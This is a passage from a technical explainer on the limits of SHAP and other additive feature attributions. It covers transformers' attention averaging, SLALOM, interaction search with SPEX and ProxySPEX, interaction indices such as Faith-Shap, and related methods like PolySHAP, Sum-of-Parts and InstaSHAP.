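where the sum runs over the features in S. This is close to the method that Enouen and Liu propose for training additive models. It differs from the regression behind SHAP in one respect. SHAP can choose new scores for every input, while here each score must be a fixed function of its own feature.

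If the GAM passes this test, SHAP will do well too. If, at a given input, the GAM is within ε of the model's output for every coalition, including the empty and full ones, then the SHAP scores predict the output for any coalition of k features to within 2(k + 1)·ε. With no error, SHAP recovers the GAM's curves under both the interventional and the conditional rule.

Failing the test is harder to interpret. In the running example, a GAM-1 that outputs x₁ makes different errors from SHAP:

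| Known features | Error of the GAM-1 | Error of SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 0 |

The interaction must cause an error on at least one input. The GAM-1's error falls entirely on the complete input, while SHAP has to be exact there, so its error is spread over the partial inputs. This GAM-1 would get a perfect score on a masked test that left out complete inputs. Any single error figure therefore depends on how heavily the test weights each coalition.

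Masked outputs can also be hard to obtain. The interventional rule requires running the original model many times, while the conditional rule usually requires a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict with missing features, so the test also covers the surrogate's mistakes. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes one way to use TabPFN as the surrogate, by giving it copies of the data with different features missing. The paper's limit of 50,000 rows in total would leave only about 49 rows for each coalition with ten features. For images, Enouen and Liu would ideally have used masking throughout training, but they started from existing networks pretrained on complete images and used masking only for fine-tuning.

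Distilling a GAM on masked inputs still gives an error averaged over inputs. For the model with the rare switch, that error would be large and would hide the fact that SHAP works well for 90% of inputs. A more direct way to check a particular prediction is to compare the SHAP scores with the model's output on a sample of coalitions at that input, as the R² measure from an earlier section does. The distilled GAM is more useful for judging whether one curve per feature can describe the whole model.

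## Can additive scores describe transformers and language models?

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than a fixed set of columns that could each have a curve plotted. SHAP treats each token in a prompt as a feature that may be present or missing. Nearly all language models are transformers, and *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can't represent an additive function of its tokens. The paper concludes that SHAP, LIME and other methods that give each token one score can't describe these models well.

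The theorem holds for a simplified transformer, but it doesn't show how good additive scores are for a single prompt. Hiding words in real prompts and recording how the output changes gives better evidence of that.

### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and mixes these lists in a step called attention. Each token j gets a score sⱼ, for how much attention it attracts, and a value vⱼ, for what it contributes. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

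αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ)

attention output = Σ αⱼ·vⱼ

Both sums run over all the tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Adding a token therefore reduces the total weight on the others.

An average doesn't record how many items went into it, and the proof relies on this. Suppose an additive model gives the word "perfect" a positive weight. Feed the transformer k copies of the word and nothing else:

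1. The copies are identical, so they have the same score and the same value v.
2. Softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k.
3. The weighted average is k·(1/k)·v = v, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for every k, so its output is the same too.

In the additive model, every extra copy raises the output. The transformer and the additive model can't agree for all k, so no setting of the transformer's parameters reproduces the additive model. The result also covers additive models that weight a word differently by position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

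Adding layers doesn't help, because copies that enter a layer identical also leave it identical, with values that don't depend on k, and the same is then true of the next layer. The argument also works for models that process text from left to right, where each copy averages over only itself and the copies before it.

### Where the proof stops

The proof requires inputs of different lengths. If every input has n tokens, a transformer can represent a linear model exactly. It gives all tokens equal attention, uses each token's weight in the linear model as its value, and multiplies the average by n. SHAP software often replaces a missing token with a mask token instead of deleting it, so the length stays the same and the theorem doesn't apply.

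The proof also leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers add to each token to mark its place in the sequence. These embeddings make the copies of "perfect" differ from one another. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would still have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that there are far more sequences than a network of realistic size could store.

That reply is too hasty, because a network can undo an average with a single division. Many transformers put a special token at the start of every input. Suppose this token carries the number 1 in a slot of its own, each word carries its weight w in another slot, and all tokens get equal attention. With n words, the averages in the two slots are 1/(n + 1) and Σw/(n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives Σw, the additive model's output. A modest network can approximate division over a limited range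 without storing any sequences. The proof does not cover this case because it treats the start token as an ordinary word.

So the theorem doesn't rule out additive functions for transformers as people build them. Whether training finds such functions is a separate question.

### Do trained transformers learn an additive rule?

Leemann and colleagues generated sequences from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst". The true log-odds of a positive label for each sequence were the sum of its words' weights. They trained three kinds of transformer on this data, all with positional embeddings: BERT, which processes a whole text at once; DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT; and GPT-2, which processes text from left to right.

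When the researchers fed in more and more copies of "perfect", the transformers' outputs hardly changed, however many layers they had. Ordinary fully connected networks followed the rising line fairly well. These are the outputs of a four-layer BERT:

| Input | True log-odds | BERT's output |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
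| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

This looks like averaging, as the theorem predicts. But the test inputs have only one or two words, unlike anything in the training data. Training sequences averaged 15 words. Fewer than one in two million would have been as short as the test inputs, and the models trained on about 25,000 sequences. The test therefore shows how transformers extrapolate, not how they handle typical inputs.

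On new sequences like those in training, additive scores did much better. A linear model fitted to the transformers' outputs had a mean squared error of 0.20 to 0.51 across the transformers. The true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear model leaves only 4% to 9% of their variance unexplained. An additive model with separate weights for each position had larger errors, from 0.43 to 0.72. The linear model is a special case of this model, so the larger errors must come from the fitting procedure.

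Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for the repeated word. For the fully connected network, each copy scored about 1.5, the true weight. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones. They present this as SHAP failing to recover the rule behind the data, but SHAP explains the model, which hadn't learned that rule. If the output is 2.5 for one or more copies and about 0 for none, symmetry and local accuracy give each of k copies a score of 2.5/k. As in the earlier OR example, these scores divide the output among the copies but don't predict the effect of deleting one.

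### A value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose an explanation with the same form as attention. In their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, each token has two scores. Its value v is the log-odds the model would output if the token were alone, and its importance s sets its weight when other tokens are present:

F = Σ αᵢ·vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

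SLALOM comes within 0.1 of all five BERT outputs in the table when "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6, and the two words have equal importance. On the typical sequences, its mean squared error was 0.07 to 0.28, lower than the linear model's for every transformer tested.

SLALOM also gives us a way to check how bad additive scores would be for a model that really works by averaging. Suppose we delete a set of tokens whose weights add up to A. The remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, and the output changes by

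−Σ αᵢ·(vᵢ − F) / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the deleted tokens. Apart from the division by 1 − A, this is additive. If we give each token the score αᵢ·(vᵢ − F), the scores understate every change by a share A.

Suppose one word in a three-word review has a value of 3 and four times the weight of each of the other two, which have a value of 0. The output is the weighted average, 12/6 = 2. Deleting both neutral words raises it to 3, but the additive scores predict a rise of only 2/3, because the deleted words have a third of the weight. In a review of 200 tokens, ten random tokens have 5% of the weight on average, and the scores' predictions are typically off by about 5%. A model can therefore differ from every additive function across all possible inputs and still be nearly additive around one long text.

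SHAP doesn't concentrate on that neighbourhood, though, because it also counts coalitions in which nearly all the words are gone.

### Does SLALOM beat SHAP?

To test fidelity, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The version of SLALOM designed for this purpose had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network. The additive methods, including SHAP and LIME, did about equally well.

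I would not credit the whole gain to SLALOM's form.

 

Much of SLALOM's advantage over SHAP probably comes from what its scores were fitted to. They were fitted to copies of the same text with up to five tokens deleted, which is almost the same task as the test, while SHAP also has to fit coalitions with very few words. Even if these transformers did work as SLALOM assumes, well-chosen additive scores would be off by only a few per cent for deletions this small. Fitting an additive model to the same deletions would settle the question.

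SHAP did at least as well when only the ranking of words mattered. In one test, Leemann and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words first and measured how far the prediction fell, with higher scores for larger falls. Averaged over three transformers, the results were:

| Reviews | SHAP | SLALOM (high-fidelity version) | SLALOM (fast version) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.868 | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.731 |
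| Restaurants | 0.854 | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.663 |

SLALOM was faster, at 2 to 4 seconds per explanation against nearly 12 for SHAP with the same number of samples.

SLALOM is also limited, because its output is a weighted average that always lies between the lowest and highest values of the tokens present. If "never" and "fails" are each negative on their own, SLALOM can't make "never fails" positive without an added term for the pair.

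### Searching for interactions in long prompts

To find such terms, Kang and colleagues treat each of the n words in a prompt as a switch that is on or off, and replace the words that are off with a token for unknown words. The model's output is then a function of the n switches. If each switch is set by an independent coin flip, the earlier results for independent features apply exactly, even when the words are closely related. As in the expansion of the AND function, the output is a sum of 2^n products of signs, one for each set of words. The best additive scores capture only the one-word terms.

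With 1,000 words, nobody can calculate 2^1000 terms. SPEX, the method Kang and colleagues propose, assumes that only a few are large and finds them as follows:

1. Choose the masking patterns so that the terms fall into a few hundred groups, and calculate only the total for each group. If large terms are rare, most groups contain at most one.
2. Repeat the measurements with certain switches flipped. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the flipped words.
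3. Read off the words in the term from its pattern of sign changes. The flips follow an error-correcting code, the kind that engineers use for noisy transmissions, so the small terms in the group seldom spoil the reading.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and search again.

This takes about 16,000 model runs for the shortest prompts and 43,000 for the longest. Kang and colleagues tested it on three tasks. A DistilBERT model judged whether film reviews were positive, and a Llama model with three billion parameters answered questions from DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires combining sentences from several articles. The table gives the average R² on random masks. The "best additive" column uses Banzhaf values, which give the best additive fit when all masks count equally.

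| Task | Length of input | SHAP | Best additive | SPEX | Terms SPEX used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | 64–127 words | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 56 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
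| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

Additivity is a real limit on short HotpotQA inputs, where no set of single-sentence scores does much better than 0.38. This makes sense for questions whose answers depend on several sentences at once. Film reviews are closer to additive.

Other additive scores do far better than SHAP on the same masks, so additivity doesn't explain SHAP's negative results. Kang and colleagues point out that SHAP values are designed to sum to the output, not to predict masked outputs. Estimation error must also matter for long texts, where the software estimates over a thousand scores at once. It is a less likely cause for the shortest reviews, where the number of samples is comparable to the number of possible masks. For those reviews, restricting the scores to additive ones lowers R² by 0.16, and using SHAP values rather than other additive scores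 lowers it by another 0.22.

The measure is also a harsh test of SHAP, because a random mask hides about half the words and leaves text that no one would write. A user who wants to know what happens if one sentence is removed cares about different coalitions, and additive scores may do better on those.

Most of the variance that additive scores miss seems to involve small groups of words or sentences. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, the best fit rises from 0.75 with single words to 0.93 with pairs and 0.98 with groups of three. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, it rises from 0.38 with single sentences to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four. Longer texts have too many possible groups for this comparison. SPEX's lead over additive scores shrinks on the longest inputs, but this may only be because SPEX finds fewer of the terms that matter.

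Interactions can add to what SHAP scores show. For example, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, then asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two appearances and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

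### Fewer model runs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using a pattern in the terms that SPEX had found. If a set of three words has a large term, for example, the pairs inside it usually do too. On samples from two tasks, dropping one word from a set with a large term left a set that also had a large term more than 80% of the time.

Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure well, because each branch adds one feature to those above it. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted trees to predict the results, and calculates the terms directly from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs.

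Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs from the same three tasks and on matching images with captions. It predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso restricted to single features. The lasso stopped improving as they added more masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This is good evidence of a limit in the additive form, since more masks would have helped the lasso if it had only lacked data. Removing the words that ProxySPEX picked out also changed the output over 20% more than removing the lasso's choices.

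About 200 terms were enough for nearly full accuracy on the reviews and captions, but the models may have used fewer separate combinations of words. A single AND of eight words expands into 256 products of signs, one for each subset of those words, so one such rule would produce both the long list and the family pattern. The trees did poorly in simulations with large terms that had no smaller relatives.

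### How many interactions does a prompt contain?

Another group of studies counts pure effects instead, with masked words as the baseline. The researchers call these effects AND interactions, because each one applies only when all its words are present. They also use OR interactions, which apply when at least one of their words is present, so that redundant words need fewer terms.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt drawn from financial texts or Wikipedia typically yields 50 to 150 interactions in models including versions of Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Phi. In one case, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the log-odds that the next word is "variation". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a model's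 output on every masked version of a multiple-choice question. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds a few large interactions and many near zero in 20 inputs.

These counts are small only relative to the number of possible sets. One of Qin and colleagues' questions has 13 words, including the answer options, so it has 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions. The top 3% would be about 490 terms, compared with 13 SHAP values.

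Lou and colleagues also compared the interactions of different models on the same prompt. The interactions that two models shared tended to involve few words and to push the output in the same direction. The rest involved more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues suggest that these unshared interactions behave like noise. But they can still make SHAP's predictions wrong when words are hidden, because hiding a word removes some of the cancelling effects and leaves others.

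Large interactions can also be fragile. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one question, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" together only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but an interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among many words were the least stable.

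Some of this instability comes from arithmetic. An AND interaction among four words is calculated by adding and subtracting the model's outputs on 16 masked versions of the input. If a change of wording shifts each output by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the shift in the interaction has a standard deviation of 4σ. A SHAP value is an average of differences between pairs of outputs, so its shift has a standard deviation of at most about 1.4σ. Combining the interactions into one score per word hides how the words interact, but it averages out much of this noise.

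## Do interaction scores and feature groups remove the limit?

SPEX searches a prompt for large interactions. A more common approach is to choose a maximum group size n in advance and score every group of up to n features. An extension of SHAP that does this is called an interaction index, and n is its order. At order 1 the index is SHAP itself, and at order d, where d is the total number of features, it lists every pure effect. In practice, users can compute only low orders.

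### Three interaction indices

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a pair of features, it averages the pair's joint effect over coalitions T of the other features:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

We can't simply list these pair scores next to the SHAP values. SHAP values already add up to the whole prediction, so the pairs would count twice. The three main indices restore the total in different ways:

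- n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg propose, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of n features and adjust the scores of smaller groups. At order 2, a feature's score is its SHAP value minus half of each of its pair scores.
- The Shapley-Taylor index gives every group smaller than n its exact pure effect. It divides each interaction of more than n features equally among the groups of n features inside it.
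- Faith-Shap extends the regression behind SHAP. It adds a term for every group of up to n features, which counts only when the whole group is present, and finds the best fit with the same coalition weights and the same sum constraint.

All three give a group S of up to n features a score of the same form:

score of S = f_S + Σ c·f_T over sets T that contain S and have more than n features

The number c depends on the index and on the sizes of S and T. If the model has no interactions of more than n features, nothing remains in the sum and every score is a pure effect. This is the full version of Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem. At order n, all three indices recover any GAM-n if the interventional rule is used or the features are independent, the same conditions under which SHAP recovers a GAM-1.

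For the running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂, order-2 interaction scores are enough. At (1, 1) the scores are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair, and they predict every coalition's value exactly. The additive function with the same SHAP values, 1.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, has scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so a single explanation now distinguishes the two functions.

### Interactions above the chosen order

The AND of four features shows what happens when the order is too low. With every input 1 and every baseline 0, its only pure effect is a four-feature interaction worth 1. Enouen and Liu tabulate the coefficients that determine how each index spreads such an interaction over smaller groups. The table gives the scores at order 2, followed by the output they predict for coalitions of each size:

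| | Each feature | Each pair | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present | 4 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/4 | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| True output | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each set of scores sums to 1, but the three sets would lead a reader to different conclusions. Two of the indices give every feature a negative score, although adding a feature never lowers the output of an AND. All three give the pairs positive scores, although no pair has any effect without the other two features.

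Raising the order to 3 changes the score of each pair from 1/3 to −1/6 under n-Shapley, from 3/10 to −1/5 under Faith-Shap and from 1/6 to 0 under Shapley-Taylor. A positive pair score therefore doesn't prove that two features reinforce each other, because its sign can depend on the order the analyst chose. The indices agree only at order 4, where the whole group scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

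The axioms don't resolve the disagreement either. Jialai She (2025) points out in *Beyond Additivity* that the original axioms single out one Shapley value, but that researchers have extended them to groups in several ways, each of which leads to a different index.

A higher order can make predictions worse. For the AND of ten features, n-Shapley values at order 2 are −2/5 for each feature and 1/9 for each pair. With five features present, they predict −0.89, while SHAP predicts 0.5 and the true output is 0. Across all coalitions, weighted as in SHAP's regression, the squared error of the n-Shapley values is about 5% larger than SHAP's. Faith-Shap can't do worse than SHAP on that measure, because it minimizes the error and could match SHAP by setting its pair scores to zero.

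Enouen and Liu state the general limit in their Theorem 2. Faith-Shap of order k succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has an interaction of more than k features. They leave the proof as an extension of the one for SHAP, so the "only if" half needs the same two corrections. The class must contain all the simpler models, and the reader must rely on the completion instead of the full set of scores.

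For a single explanation, the limit holds without these assumptions and applies to all three indices. With ten features, an order-2 index gives 55 scores for 1,023 pure effects, which leaves 968 dimensions undetermined, compared with 1,013 for SHAP. For example, with four features, a function that adds 0.3 for each pair of features present and subtracts 0.2 for each feature present has the same Faith-Shap scores as the AND. Removing one feature lowers this function's output from 1 to 0.3, but the AND's from 1 to 0.

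### The cost of a higher order

The number of scores grows quickly with the order:

| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 |

Without further assumptions, a regression needs at least as many coalitions as it has scores to fit. For a long prompt, order-2 scores therefore take a lot of computation, and order-3 scores are infeasible.

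Larger interactions are also harder to estimate precisely. The previous section's calculation for four-word interactions extends to any size. If each coalition value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the pure effect of k features has standard deviation 2^(k/2)·σ. This is 2.8σ for three features and 11.3σ for seven, which may explain why Bordt and von Luxburg's checkerboard test gave a precise estimate for three features but not for seven.

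Errors also appear in the smaller groups, whose true effects are zero. The standard deviations for all groups within the interaction add up to about 13σ for three features and about 480σ for seven. This is consistent with the spurious interactions in the test when there were too few samples.

Finally, interaction scores become harder to read as they involve more features. A heat map can show a two-feature effect, but no equally simple picture exists for four features. *Beyond Additivity* warns that higher-order effects are hard to communicate and may overwhelm practitioners, and that complex terms may reflect noise or correlated features.

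Bordt and von Luxburg's solution is a bar chart that divides each interaction equally among its features and colours the shares by the number of features involved. The coloured parts of a feature's bar sum to its SHAP value. In a random forest that predicts income, the chart revealed interactions among many features. It shows how much of a SHAP value comes from such interactions, but not which features they involve.

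### Using interactions to estimate SHAP values

Dividing every group's score equally among its members recovers the SHAP values from any of the three indices. In the AND of four features, each feature has a Faith-Shap score of −1/5 and belongs to three pairs that each score 3/10. Adding half of each pair's score gives −1/5 + 3·(3/10)/2 = 1/4, which is the feature's SHAP value.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses this fact to estimate ordinary SHAP values. It adds interaction terms to the additive function that KernelSHAP fits to a sample of coalitions, then divides each interaction term equally among its features. The richer function follows the model more closely, so the estimates are more accurate for the same number of model runs. They approach the exact SHAP values as the sample grows to include every coalition, whichever interactions the analyst chooses.

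The paper also explains paired sampling, a popular trick in which the software always samples a coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. KernelSHAP with paired sampling fits no pair terms, yet it gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with every pair included.

This reduces estimation error but does not remove the limit. The user still receives one score per feature, and even perfect estimates for the AND of four features would be 1/4 each.

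### Learned groups of features

Another approach is to score a few well-chosen groups instead of every group up to a given size. An earlier section described You and colleagues' proof that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. Their method, Sum-of-Parts, tries to learn useful groups for images and text. It starts with a trained model and keeps it fixed:

1. An attention module looks at the whole input and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words.
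2. The original model makes a prediction from each group alone, with everything else hidden.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

You and colleagues train the two attention modules on the right answers, with no labels for the groups. The resulting explanation is exact by design, since the output is the sum of the group contributions. But it explains the new model, which is less accurate than the original:

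| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts | Top fifth of features by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (error rate) | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Maps of matter in the universe (squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Questions about a text (error rate) | 31.8% | 36.6% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the original model's error when it is given only the features that SHAP ranks highest. This test is hard on SHAP because SHAP gets only one group of features, while Sum-of-Parts can combine 20, and because You and colleagues allowed SHAP only 20 model runs per input, which is very few for an image with many patches. Relative to the original model, which is the more informative comparison, the error rate on photographs nearly triples.

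The groups look sensible. On photographs, they overlapped with the labelled object more than those of any other method tested, scoring 0.63 against 0.39 for SHAP, where 1 is a perfect match. Five groups worked about as well as 20, so the explanations can be short.

You and colleagues also checked whether the first module encoded the answer in the shapes of the groups. A classifier trained on the shapes alone did no better than chance. In work with cosmologists, the groups suggested that the model relied more on empty regions than on dense clusters to estimate the average density of matter.

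A group's score still doesn't show how the features in the group combine. If a group of two features contributes 1, the original model could be computing their AND, their OR or their average. The weights can also change from one input to the next, as SHAP scores do, because both attention modules depend on the whole input. Sum-of-Parts therefore identifies which features the model used together on one input, but doesn't give a rule that a reader could apply to other inputs.

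### Changing the scale of the value function

Some interactions disappear on a different scale, as the example of a rectangle's area showed. *Beyond Additivity* describes a method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, that learns the scale from the data. It looks for an increasing function T and one score γᵢ per feature such that, for every coalition S,

T(v(S)) ≈ Σ γᵢ over the features in S

after shifting v so that the empty coalition is worth 0. The method alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, it finds the best increasing T by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. With T fixed, it improves the scores and sets all but the largest few to zero. It applies to a feature's importance for the model as a whole, where v(S) might be the accuracy achieved with the features in S, and not to single predictions.

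Suppose that coalitions of one, two and three features are worth 1, 3 and 7. All seven pure effects then equal 1, so a full list of interactions would look complicated. But log(1 + v) is additive, because it equals log 2 times the number of features, so the whole game can be described by three equal scores and one curve that converts their sum back to v.

Rescaling works only if feature i adds the same amount, γᵢ, to every coalition on the new scale. A feature that raises the value of one coalition must therefore raise the value of all of them. An AND fails because a feature adds nothing until all the others are present, and an OR fails because a feature adds nothing once another is present. The running example also fails because, at (1, 1), x₂ adds 0 on its own and 1 when x₁ is known. Rescaling can therefore remove interactions that come from the choice of units, but not the interactions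 in these examples.

The experiments are less convincing than the idea. In a model of house prices, changing the measure of accuracy made a minor feature the leading one under ordinary Shapley values, while the new method's scores hardly changed. But the second measure was an increasing function of the first, and the new method uses only the order of the coalition values, so it would give nearly the same scores for both measures even if those scores were wrong.

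On prostate cancer data, ordinary Shapley values gave over 10% of the importance to whether the cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles, while the new method gave it almost none. Jialai She supports the new method's result with standard tests of whether this feature adds anything once the others are known. Shapley values also count what a feature contributes without the others, so the two methods may measure different things.

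### Replacing the black box

Enouen and Liu's remedy, InstaSHAP, trains a GAM-k that provides its own SHAP values. It trains on masked inputs, like the distillation test in an earlier section, but gives each group of up to k features its own term, which is included only when all the group's features are unmasked. The training gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, as in the regression behind SHAP.

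The masking solves the identification problem from the first section. A GAM-2 trained only on complete inputs from the running example can predict perfectly by putting the whole function x₁ + x₁·x₂ into its pair term and leaving the single-feature terms at zero, which makes its curves useless. Under masking, the pair term is zero when x₂ is missing, so the curve for x₁ has to predict the average output, x₁, by itself, leaving x₁·x₂ for the pair term. The terms are then pure effects, and dividing each one equally among its features gives the SHAP values after one run of the model.

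In tests on artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP's estimates were consistently more accurate than FastSHAP's because its structure suited the functions it was learning. It doesn't have this advantage when the original model relies on interactions among more than k features, as the bird classifier appears to do.

If a GAM-k is accurate enough, a reader can inspect its terms directly and has less need for SHAP. The limit of additivity then reduces the model's accuracy, which is easy to measure, instead of causing a hidden error in the explanation.

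### Do additive models with interactions stay explainable?

Exact SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a GAM-1, although SHAP needs only one average per feature. *Additive Models Explained* shows that how hard those averages are to compute depends on the curves and the data. With independent features, the exact calculation is fast if the curves are splines (smooth, piecewise polynomials) or if each feature has only a few possible values. If the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the features are continuous, the calculation is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. This is a worst-case result for exact values, and sampling can still give good estimates.

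The calculation is also #P-complete for any of these GAM-1 models if SHAP explains the yes/no label instead of the underlying score. Turning a score into a label can create interactions, just as additive log-odds produced an AND in an earlier example.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study the effect of adding interaction terms to an additive model. They explain a model's answer by finding the smallest set of features that guarantees it when their values stay fixed, however the other features vary within a given range. This is a different kind of explanation from SHAP. Their models are sums of small neural networks, each of which takes one group of features as input.

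For a GAM-1, this set is relatively easy to find. An algorithm can calculate how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite answer, then let features vary, starting with those that could push it least and stopping before the guarantee would fail. The number of checks grows linearly with the size of the model.

Interactions spoil this method because two terms can share a feature. In an example from the paper, a model has one term for x₁ and x₂ and another for x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed, the terms have these values:

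| | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ guarantees a positive answer. Checking the terms separately would give a worst case of −4, which can't happen because x₂ can't be 0 and 1 at once. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, at some fixed interaction size, finding the smallest set is already as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted neural network. The theorem doesn't show that pairwise interactions alone make it this hard.

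One way around the problem is to accept the separate worst cases, which gives a valid guarantee but may fix more features than necessary. The other is to let features interact only within small clusters. The method for a GAM-1 then works on whole clusters and finds the smallest set.

In tests on nine tabular datasets, the restriction changed the accuracy of a GAM-2 by less than two percentage points. On every dataset, the explanations were shorter on average than those from two standard search methods. On the HELOC credit dataset, they fixed 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the search methods. They took about 12 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes or more for the search methods.

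Allowing larger interactions improved accuracy modestly but made the smallest set harder to find. On a version of the bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 91.8% with groups of three and 93.0% with groups of four. The method found the smallest set for every test input with pairs or groups of three, but finding it was much harder with groups of four because the clusters were larger.
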